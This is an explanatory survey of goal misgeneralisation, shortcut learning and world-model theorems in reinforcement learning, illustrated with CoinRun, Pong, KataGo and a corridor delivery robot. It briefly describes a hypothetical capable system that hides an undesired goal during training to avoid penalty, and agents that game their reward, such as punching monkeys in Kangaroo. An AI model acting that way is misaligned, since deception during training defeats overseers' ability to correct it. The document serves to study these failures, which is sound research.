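The CoinRun researchers set out to produce the failure, but a DeepMind team found a case by accident. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, an expert player visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned that following the expert earned reward. After training, the team replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and accumulated negative reward.

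The agent kept following the other player even though it could observe that its reward was negative. An agent can observe a reward without learning from it, and following had always earned reward during training, so this agent had probably never needed to stop when its score fell.

According to *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, the anti-expert case arose without special effort, but the researchers had to do more to produce some of their other examples. One was a game in which an agent kept collecting shields after it no longer needed them. To get this result, they had to adjust the set-up quite a bit, for instance by making the monsters faster, because the agent had learned to run away from the monsters instead of picking up shields. These examples show that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens.

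### The argument from underdetermination

Two policies in the corridor show why a correct reward may not be enough. Both are judged under the repaired reward and, as before, the robot starts in cell 1 and the discount is 0.9. "Go right four times" moves right in cells 1 to 4, puts the parcel down in cell 5 and leaves it there, wherever the recipient is. "Go to the recipient" takes the shortest path to the recipient and puts the parcel down there.

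| Recipient's cell | Return of "go right four times" | Return of "go to the recipient" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (always the case in training) | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

No amount of training with the recipient in cell 5 gives the robot a reason to learn one policy rather than the other. The general argument has four premises:

1. Training depends only on what the agent does in the training situations.
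2. In those situations, the same behaviour is best for the intended goal and for some other goal.
3. In some new situation, the best behaviour for the other goal does very badly by the intended one.
4. Training is indifferent between agents that do equally well in the training situations.

Training may therefore produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in the new situation. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The proof needs little beyond the premises. An agent that is optimal for the intended goal in training and for the wrong goal elsewhere performs perfectly in training, so a training procedure that doesn't favour one perfect performer over another may produce it. Their definition of competence requires optimal behaviour in every new situation considered, and the CoinRun agent would not meet it.

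In ordinary reinforcement learning, training depends only on behaviour, but designers could change this. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, to provide some of the feedback.

The second premise, that the two goals agree in training, is stronger than the argument needs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) allows for a few training situations in which the goals diverge. Practical algorithms stop when the return is close to the best possible, and an agent with the wrong goal may get that close if such situations are rare. Suppose the recipient stands in cell 2 in 2 per cent of training episodes. "Go right four times" then earns $0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.018$ less than the best achievable average of 0.661, a loss of less than 3 per cent. An algorithm that stops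 once it reaches 97 per cent of the best return could therefore end with either policy.

Indifference is the most doubtful premise, because real algorithms learn some solutions more readily than others, and this tendency might favour the intended goal. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that training *may* produce the wrong goal, and the CoinRun results show that it sometimes does.

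### Whether the agent has a goal at all

"Go right four times" could be a fixed habit with no goal behind it. Langosco and colleagues address this by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One treats it as the pursuit of some goal $R$, and the other as the output of a "device" $d$, which reacts to each observation in a fixed way:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

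Here $\eta$ gives the prior probability of each goal or device. Under the formal definition, a policy has misgeneralised its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the goal explanation fits better on average than the device explanation ($p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$).

They tried this on a 20 by 20 grid. For paths that led to where the goal used to be, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that they came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for paths imitating a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random when off it. The test therefore separated a wrong goal from a loss of capability. But the researchers had scripted the paths, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it does not establish that the CoinRun agent has a goal. Still, that agent gets past enemies and obstacles in levels it has never seen,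 which would be hard to explain as a simple habit. The corridor robot is a weaker case, because a table with five entries describes everything it does.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter can try a different piece of cheese, but there is always a finer distinction left to test. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

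This objection also applies to CoinRun, where "move right" and "go to the wall" were both plausible goals until the researchers made the wall permeable. Any precise statement of the agent's goal is therefore provisional. But the agent still competently went somewhere other than the coin, and designers mostly need to predict such behaviour.

Attributing goals to agents seems to help predict their behaviour, at least in simple mazes. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. They used some of the pairs to calculate a score for each object, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about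 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. The agents had trained with only one goal object at a time, and their training had not required consistent choices between objects.

### Inductive bias

If several goals fit the training situations equally well, which one the agent learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to learn some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn goals that depend on simpler features or offer more frequent progress than the intended goal.

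The direction of the bias can be hard to guess. In one of their mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red diagonal line 89 per cent of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more in their mazes. Both teams used PPO to train convolutional networks, a common type for processing images. Inductive bias therefore settles which goal an agent learns, but apparently minor details of the task can change the result.

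It is also debatable whether either choice is wrong. Yellow gems and red lines had never appeared in training, so the reward did not determine which the agent should prefer. Langosco and colleagues therefore count choosing the gem as goal misgeneralisation only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. CoinRun has no such ambiguity, because the coin remains the only source of reward.

Brown and Young had some success predicting the bias with a model that uses an agent's training history to estimate which objects it will pursue. When they fitted the model only to agents trained on a single goal, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained on one goal and then another. However, the method relies on measurements from many similar agents, all with the same network design and in one kind of maze.

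### Varied training

The most obvious remedy is to include training situations in which the intended goal and competing goals call for different behaviour. How many are needed depends on the task. In another of Langosco's mazes, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent still used location as a cue unless the region was quite large.

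Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the share of revealing levels needed for agents to learn the intended goal in three maze tasks. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, 1 per cent was enough in one task. In the other two, including a version of keys and chests, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. The 2 per cent that greatly helped in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every task.

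Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing the levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. In the corridor, the regret of "go right four times" is 0 when the recipient is in cell 5, 0.9 in cell 2 and 1 in cell 1. A procedure that selects levels with high regret would therefore move the recipient out of cell 5, even if the designers had not noticed that the robot was ignoring her. They prove that an agent whose worst regret is close to the minimum cannot lose much return, however the levels change within the permitted range.

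In their experiments, regret-based training usually needed fewer revealing levels than ordinary training. The best version, which used the exact maximum return for each level, worked at every nonzero share of these levels they tried, down to 0.001 per cent. Calculating that return requires solving the level, so engineers will usually have to estimate it. In keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training when it relied on estimates. The approach also needs a way to generate revealing levels, and the reward must be correct in them.

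Continuing to train the agent after deployment does not remove the problem, because the agent still has to act before it can learn from the result. DeepMind's *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes a tree-chopping agent that never stopped learning. It learned to chop as fast as it could and wiped out the trees, although it would have done better to let them grow back. The trees eventually returned and the agent recovered, but it could not have recovered if the trees had been gone permanently.

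Varied training would also fail if the agent understood that it was in training. Shah and colleagues imagine a very capable system that has an undesired goal and knows its designers will penalise it for acting on that goal. It would behave in training just like a system with the intended goal, however varied the situations were.

### Evidence from language models

The coin experiment is still the standard illustration of goal misgeneralisation, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the concept. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 by Abdel Sadek's team and by Brown and Young confirm that the effect occurs outside CoinRun, but their agents are also small networks trained from scratch in simple mazes. Brown and Young found that, in their mazes, preferences an agent had learned for its first goal persisted after it had trained on a different one. This may matter for language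 models, which developers train in several stages.

The DeepMind team found an early example in Gopher, a language model. They showed it ten worked examples in which the model had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression such as x + y − 3. Given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher still asked at least one question before answering, such as "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to treat asking questions as a goal, although in the examples it was only a means to an answer.

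With language models, it can be hard to tell whether the reward was correct. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, would explain how best to rob a grocery store. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, but the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so some might have rewarded such an answer. The DeepMind team suggest asking whether the raters would have preferred a refusal. If so, the model misgeneralised its goal; otherwise, it gamed its specification. The team asked InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that the raters would have disagreed with one another.

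A more recent experiment tested whether a language model depends on the sort of accidental cues that misled the CoinRun agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of mazes and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped the start with the goal, so it was evidently not just heading for a particular corner.

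When a maze contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. This resembles the keys-and-chests agent, but the researchers prompted an existing model instead of training one on these mazes, so the behaviour cannot be traced to a particular correct reward. It is also unclear whether the model was pursuing the key, since some of those moves could have been navigation errors. Arghal and colleagues argue more generally that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. They therefore also decoded the model's internal activity and found a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with that map.

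## Shortcut policies, when the right actions rest on the wrong cues

Suppose the designers of the corridor robot let the recipient wait in any of the five cells during training. The robot can also observe the recipient's dog, which always sits at her feet. Because the dog moves with her, "take the parcel to the recipient" and "take the parcel to the dog" earn the same return in every training episode, however often she changes cells.

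A robot that relies on the dog has learned a shortcut policy, since the dog is not part of the task. If the dog stays at home, the robot has no cue to follow, even though the corridor is now simpler. If the dog sits in cell 2 while its owner stands in cell 5, the robot still navigates well but delivers the parcel to cell 2.

Delivering to the dog looks just like goal misgeneralisation, and some researchers treat shortcut learning and goal misgeneralisation as equivalent. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a collection of altered Atari games, describes goal misgeneralisation as the name for shortcut learning in deep reinforcement learning. The terms are worth keeping apart because a robot without its cue may lose the ability to do the task, whereas the CoinRun agent ran past the coin with its skills intact. But the boundary is not sharp, because when the robot carries a parcel to the dog,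 we can't tell from its behaviour whether the dog is its goal or only its means of finding the owner.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a simple video game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Points are a faithful reward because winning them is the purpose of the game.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that agents can do well at Pong by watching the wrong object. The game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the height of the ball with a small delay. The correlation between the two heights is above 0.99, so the paddle's height accounts for more than 98 per cent of the variation in the ball's height. An agent can therefore place its own paddle almost as well by copying the opponent as by tracking the ball.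 The opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

The researchers found this with an agent whose decisions a person can read. Its input is a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions and other properties. Fixed functions calculate relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and another algorithm then converts the trained network into a decision tree. In the Pong position they examined, the tree selected a move based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of information about the ball.

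Ordinary deep networks do not provide such an explanation, so researchers often use importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a decision. For standard Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch. But a map shows only which parts influenced the decision, not how the agent used them. An agent that inferred the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and used the ball itself for something else could produce the same map as an agent that tracked the ball.

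To check, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing. Both the deep agents and the decision trees fell to the level of random play. The team then trained new tree-based agents without the opponent among their inputs. These agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent by returning steep shots that the opponent has difficulty reaching, so the game did not require the opponent's position. The repair was simple, but a person who understood Pong had to choose which object to remove.

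### Easier games as a test

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on easier versions of games. Most robustness tests make a task harder, which makes a drop in performance difficult to interpret, because people do worse on harder tasks too. Someone who has grasped a game should do at least as well when an obstacle disappears or an opponent slows down, but an agent may do much worse if its cue disappears along with the obstacle.

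These tests used HackAtari, which alters Atari games by overwriting values in the console's working memory while a game runs. It can hide the opponent in Pong, stop the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway, or keep monkeys from appearing in Kangaroo. In another version of Pong, the "lazy" opponent stands still after returning the ball, so its paddle stops tracking the ball just when the agent has to work out where the ball is going, although everything on the screen looks familiar.

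The team trained agents on the original games and tested them on the altered ones without further training. The agents used standard model-free algorithms, which learn what to do without learning to predict what will happen next in the game. Some learned from pixels and others from descriptions of the objects on the screen. The most robust of the pixel-based agents used IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of a game at once.

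The researchers also asked people to play the original and simplified versions of 15 games. The paper reports the number of participants inconsistently, as 128, 134 and 160. Human scores rose on 13 games and fell on 2. IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15. Object-centric agents lost less, but they still failed on many changes to the gameplay.

Specification gaming, like a shortcut, can make an agent's score drop when a game gets easier. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from the monkeys. The game gives more points for punching monkeys on the bottom floor, so agents tend to stay there and punch. Delfosse and colleagues corrected this specification gaming in 2024 by adding a reward based on the distance to the joey. Removing the monkeys would make the rescue easier, but it would also take away the points an agent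 gets from punching them. The agent's score would fall even if it had read the screen perfectly and done exactly what its reward favoured.

The same group has since rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026, *JAXtari*). HackAtari could change only what the console kept in memory, which mostly meant switching things off. In the new versions, researchers can also move the ladders in Kangaroo, replace the pictures of objects or turn bonuses into penalties. The team trained agents with PPO on 15 unmodified games and tested them on altered ones. The agents rarely improved and generally did worse, so the earlier finding extends to a more varied set of changes.

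But not all of these changes test for shortcuts. An agent that keeps collecting a bonus after it becomes a penalty has no information about the new rule unless the game displays it. A person without instructions would make the same mistake at first.

### Ring-shaped groups in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo is a program that plays Go far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program that researchers trained to beat KataGo. This program leads KataGo into forming a ring-shaped, or cyclic, group of stones, then captures the group when KataGo fails to protect it in time.

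The attack could still win even when KataGo used up to ten million visits per move, where a visit is one step of its search through possible continuations. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The cue behind KataGo's mistake is less clear than in Pong. KataGo presumably evaluates whether a group is safe using patterns that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. The case is valuable because nobody changed the rules, the reward or the appearance of the board. Every position was legal, and human players can easily handle the shapes involved.

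KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, in which the program trains on positions from the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker won 65 per cent of its games against a defended version from December 2023, with KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. The developer then added positions from that attack to the training, but another attacker, which formed a larger and more oblong ring, won 56 per cent of games against a version from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

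These rates are lower than the original attack's, so the defence made attacks harder. But KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings more than rings in general. A person who understood why the first ring died would probably recognise the danger in a longer one.

### From a lower score to a lack of understanding

Understanding is an abstract construct, and a change in score is only a way of measuring it. *JAXtari* describes such changes as a "proxy" for whether an agent has learned the causes that matter in a game or brittle rules of thumb. Questions about construct validity therefore apply to the test as well as the reward. An agent's score could fall because it never grasped the task, or because it did but something kept it from acting on that understanding.

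The most obvious alternative explanation is that any unfamiliar input can break a neural network. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five kinds of agent on 13 Atari games. One learned from pixels. The others received lists of objects, with positions measured either from a corner of the screen (absolute) or from a chosen object, usually the player's character (relative). They then tested the agents on ten altered games from HackAtari and, separately, on games whose picture they had shifted slightly without changing anything else.

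| Agent | Loss on altered games | Loss when the picture shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, convolutional network | 7% | 88% |
| Objects, simple network, absolute positions | 62% | 44% |
| Objects, simple network, relative positions | 7% | 5% |
| Objects, transformer, absolute positions | 30% | 50% |
| Objects, transformer, relative positions | 4% | 1% |

Shifting the picture in Pong and Freeway nearly destroyed the pixel-based agent's performance, even though the games themselves stayed the same. A large drop can therefore come from fragile perception alone. One could still call the agent's reliance on objects appearing at particular places on the screen a shortcut, but the drop is weak evidence that the agent had misunderstood the purpose of the game.

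The pixel-based agent's loss of only 7 per cent on the altered games does not necessarily contradict the 2025 study, because the tests differ. Some of the ten alterations, such as added gravity in Breakout or a different level of Ms. Pac-Man, were not simplifications. The figures are also averages over the middle half of the results, so a complete collapse in two games out of ten would barely affect them.

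The 2025 study's main evidence against the objection about unfamiliar input comes from its object-based agents, which do not have to interpret pixels but still failed on many gameplay changes. This weakens the objection but does not settle it, because a list of coordinates can also be unfamiliar. When Derstroff and colleagues added the same offset to every absolute position, the object-based agents lost about half of their performance.

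Relative positions remove this weakness by simple arithmetic. If every object moves by $b$, an object at $p$ and a player at $q$ are still the same distance apart:

$$(p + b) - (q + b) = p - q$$

The agent receives exactly the same input as before, so it behaves the same way. Its robustness comes from the designers' choice of input, not from anything it worked out about the game. A poor choice can also hurt performance. In a simulated game of tag, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode when it measured positions from the player, but 0.7 when it measured them from an irrelevant moving object. Neither passing nor failing a robustness test therefore proves whether an agent understands its task.

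Pong remains the strongest case because several kinds of evidence support it, not just a falling score. Researchers could see from the decision tree which cue the agent used, and from the game's code why the cue worked. Hiding the cue ruined the agent's play, and agents trained without it did not need it. The evidence for the deep agents is less direct because nobody could read their decisions in the same way. An experimenter could strengthen it by also hiding something irrelevant of about the same size. If an agent coped with that change but not with a hidden paddle, the unfamiliarity of the altered screen would be a poor explanation for its failure.

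### What human players already know

People come to an Atari game already knowing that balls bounce and cars are dangerous, and the games' designers relied on such knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues also suggest, in *Human-level but not human-like*, that deep reinforcement learning does not use visual information the way humans do, even when it plays at a human level. A person who improves at a simplified game may be drawing on decades of experience that the agent never had.

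The 2025 experiment gave its human players further advantages. They always played the altered version after practising on the original, and the paper's sample instructions explain what has changed. The agents had also practised on the original, for far longer, but they received no explanation and could not learn during the test. Some of the humans' improvement on the 13 games may therefore come from practice or the instructions. A fairer comparison would randomise the order of the two versions and leave the change unexplained.

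People and agents did not have the same information, which seriously weakens the conclusion that people learn better from the same information. It does much less to weaken the conclusion that the agents lack something people have. A Pong agent that cannot play without seeing its opponent has not learned that the ball is what matters, however people came to know it. The designers took this knowledge for granted. Returning the ball was so obviously the task to them that nobody thought to check whether the training required an agent to look at the ball.

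### Agents that still outscore people

Even after its scores dropped, IMPALA remained above the human reference score on average. In Pong with the lazy opponent, it won by an average of 6 points, while the human participants lost by an average of 12.2. Someone who saw only these results would be unlikely to conclude that the humans understood the game better.

Delfosse and colleagues base their case on how each player's score changed, not on who scored higher. This is a reasonable way to look for shortcuts, because a high score can come from fast and precise control. A novice may know exactly where the paddle should go and still be too slow to get it there. But comparing changes introduces its own bias, because an agent close to the maximum score cannot improve much, while a novice who is losing badly can. That humans improved and agents did not is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.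 However, a limit on the maximum score cannot explain why the agents' scores fell by more than half on 10 of 15 games.

The study's title claims more than its experiments can support. The experiments show that agents with very high scores often depend on details that people can do without. They do not measure intelligence in general, and they cover one family of agents, trained separately on fixed games.

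Such agents are still the best players of those games. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained for a single game ranked first on 14 of 16 games, ahead of vision-language models, which process both images and text and know far more about the world. The runs lasted only 30 seconds, but they show that score rankings depend little on general knowledge, so an agent that never learned to watch the ball in Pong may still outscore a model that can explain the rules.

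## World models and what a high score shows about understanding

An agent can win at Pong without learning to watch the ball, so a high score in one game is weak evidence that it understands the game. Success at many different tasks in the same environment is stronger evidence. If the corridor robot could go to any cell on request and bring back a parcel from there, it would presumably have some information about what its actions do. Recent theorems make this precise and also show how little we can conclude from success at a single task.

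This information is a world model, which can be used to predict what each action will lead to. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term loosely, for anything from video generators to learned simulators. The theorems use it more narrowly, for an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, where $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

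*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that agents competent at a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. For such agents, this refutes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 claim that intelligent behaviour can do without internal representations because the world is its own best model.

### Competence at many goals

Their agents are goal-conditioned, so they receive a goal along with the state and choose actions based on both. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in a fixed order. Goals can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, $n$, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

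The failure rate, $\delta$, compares the agent with the best possible one. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 achieves each goal up to the given depth at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between them do not change. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random.

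Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, for any depth above 1. If the true probability is $P$, the estimate is wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

"Determines" means that someone could calculate the estimate just by giving the agent goals and watching what it chooses, without looking inside its network.

The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose the corridor has a slippery floor, so that "right" takes the robot from cell 2 to cell 3 with probability $P$ and otherwise leaves it where it is. An experimenter who wants to know $P$ gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

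- start with the action "right", then make 50 attempts to move right from cell 2, of which *at most* $k$ succeed; or
- start with the action "left", then make 50 such attempts, of which *more than* $k$ succeed.

The robot can take as long as it likes to return to cell 2 between attempts, but it cannot influence how many succeed. Its opening move is therefore a bet on the number of successes. "More than $k$" is the better bet when $k$ is small, and "at most $k$" when $k$ is large. A perfect robot switches at the median number of successes, which is within 1 of $50P$, so dividing the switching point by 50 gives an estimate of $P$. A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, but only where the two bets have similar chances of winning, because anywhere else the wrong bet would push its failure rate over the limit.

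Each attempt counts as two sub-goals and the opening move as one, so 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. If $P$ is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{100 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.075$$

The bound is cautious. In this example, the probability of at most 24 successes is 0.44 and that of more than 24 is 0.56. A robot that bet on the less likely outcome would have a success rate only 80 per cent of the best robot's, which is too low for its failure rate. At $k = 25$ the two probabilities are reversed, so the robot has to switch and the estimate is exactly 0.5.

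The table gives the bound for $P = 0.5$ at other depths and failure rates.

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

A bound of 0.71 is useless, since an estimate of a probability whose true value is 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. But an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one must still encode a fairly accurate model if it maintains that rate at a depth of 1,001. Rare events are an exception. If $P$ is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is about 0.015, which is more than $P$, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard.

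Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered models fell from 0.066 to 0.031 as the test goals became longer. The models were accurate on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. These agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent built without a model will develop one.

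### Randomness, hidden states and fewer goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, cannot see the whole state, or are competent at fewer goals.

An agent that may randomise could choose between the outcomes of every either-or goal by tossing a coin. Because one of the two outcomes always occurs, its failure rate would be at most 0.5, even though its choices would reveal nothing. The extension therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5. Its guarantee is also weaker, allowing an error of about 0.12 in the slippery corridor instead of 0.075.

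The result for hidden states is more surprising, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals concern the true states and have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually make its 50 attempts. It only has to place the right bet at the start, which requires information about $P$. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and points out that the result can fail if the goals concern what the agent observes. When everything looks the same, the best policy for such goals does not depend on $P$. The extension is therefore a weak reason to expect agents with poor sensors to learn their environment, since few designers would set goals whose completion the agent cannot detect.

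The original either-or goals are also unwieldy, because 24 successes in 50 attempts can come in an enormous number of orders. Cifuentes shows that goals with two alternatives are enough, such as $r$ successes in a row or $s$ failures in a row. The agent's choice indicates whether $P^r$ or $(1-P)^s$ is larger, and varying $r$ and $s$ narrows down $P$.

All these results still require the agent to meet the standard on every goal in the set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead assumes a limit on the average failure rate over a set of test goals, which an evaluator could realistically measure. But the average failure rate then adds its own term to the error bound, so the bound never falls below that rate, however long the goals are. In the original theorem, long enough goals bring the error as close to zero as one likes.

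### Immediate goals and single rewards

Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover a non-trivial model from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals that must come true immediately after its first action. For example, a robot in cell 2 that has to be in cell 3 at the next step chooses "right", whether "right" works 90 per cent of the time or 10 per cent. Its choice shows that no other action is more likely to work, but not how likely "right" is to work. Their general proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal there, so any policy is compatible with any value of $P$ from 0 to 1.

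Neither theorem applies to the agents that played CoinRun and Pong or stacked bricks. They learned to collect reward over many steps, so they were not limited to immediate outcomes. But each trained on a single reward and could not be given another goal. They therefore don't meet the premise that the agent is competent at many goals, and the conclusion that its policy contains an accurate world model doesn't follow. A Pong agent's high score doesn't prove that it has an accurate model of the game, though it might have one.

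The corridor shows that an optimal agent may need to know very little. Suppose the floor is no longer slippery, the recipient is in cell 5 and the robot receives its reward for delivering the parcel to her. The fixed sequence "right, right, right, right, put down" is then optimal, and the robot does not need to observe which cell it is in. The sequence would be the same whether "left" moved the robot left, did nothing or set off an alarm, so nobody could work out from it what "left" does.

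The good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is often taken to show that every successful controller must be a model of the system it controls. Richens and colleagues object that the "model" in that theorem may be a policy that takes the same action in every state. Such a policy, like the fixed sequence, does not predict the consequences of other actions.

Someone who knows that the fixed sequence is optimal does learn a little about "left", namely that it is not a shortcut to cell 5. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) measure this kind of information in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*. They start from complete ignorance, with all possible transition probabilities equally likely, and ask how much one learns from knowing which policy is optimal for a given reward.

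With just the five cells, the actions "left" and "right", and a reward for being in cell 5, there are $2^5 = 32$ policies that assign an action to every cell. Swapping the effects of the two actions in the cells where two policies differ turns an environment where one is optimal into an environment where the other is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are rare enough to ignore. Learning which policy is optimal rules out 31 of every 32 environments, which gives 5 bits of information. In general, the optimal policy provides $N \log_2 m$ bits for $N$ states and $m$ actions, for any reward that is not the same in every state. A complete model of the five-cell environment consists of 40 independent probabilities, so 5 bits leave almost all of it undetermined.

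In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which parts of an environment an agent has modelled correctly. They argue that nobody should expect a realistic agent to be competent everywhere, and that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of the parts that are irrelevant to their task. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition, and certify the transitions on which the agent does well.

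In one experiment, an agent used an incomplete model to plan routes through a 625-state maze. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Certification requires the true probabilities or good estimates of them, so it is mainly useful where engineers have a simulator or plenty of recorded data. It also showed where the agent's model was wrong, which a total score would not have done.

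### Prediction, purpose and adaptation

People who say that an agent understands its task may mean that it can predict what its actions will do, that it knows what the task is for, or that it can adapt when something changes. A world model lets an agent make such predictions, but it does not provide knowledge of what the task is for.

Two corridor robots with the same perfect world model could behave differently only because their rewards differ. One plans for the original doormat reward and works out that it should pick the parcel up and put it down for ever. The other plans to leave the parcel with the recipient. They agree about the consequences of every action, including that the loop will keep taking the parcel away from her. A more accurate model would only help a robot with the doormat reward find the loop sooner.

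The same separation is built into the theorems. The environment has no reward, and the agent receives its goal from outside. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a world model and a policy. Their theorem recovers the world model from a policy and its goals, so the goals have to be known in advance. Zhu similarly assumes in the introduction that the agent is told its task but has to work out what kind of environment it is in. Zhu treats the reward as given and remarks that designing a suitable one is an important engineering problem in itself.

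The corridor's states do not include anyone's reactions, but a sufficiently rich world model would include people. It might predict that the recipient will complain if the robot keeps taking her parcel away, which is a good clue to the purpose of a delivery. However, this prediction affects what a planning robot does only if the robot's goal gives complaints some weight.

Whether a world model is enough for adaptation depends on what changes. If the environment stays the same and the robot receives a new goal, such as taking the parcel to cell 2, an accurate model contains everything it needs to make a new plan. But Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent "knows".

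Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, because it can depend on causal relations. In the earlier example, the recipient and her dog always change cells together, and the transition probabilities could be the same whether the dog follows her or she follows the dog. This makes no difference to a robot that makes deliveries while the pair stay together. But if somebody ties the dog up in cell 2, the robot can't predict where the recipient will go without knowing which of them leads.

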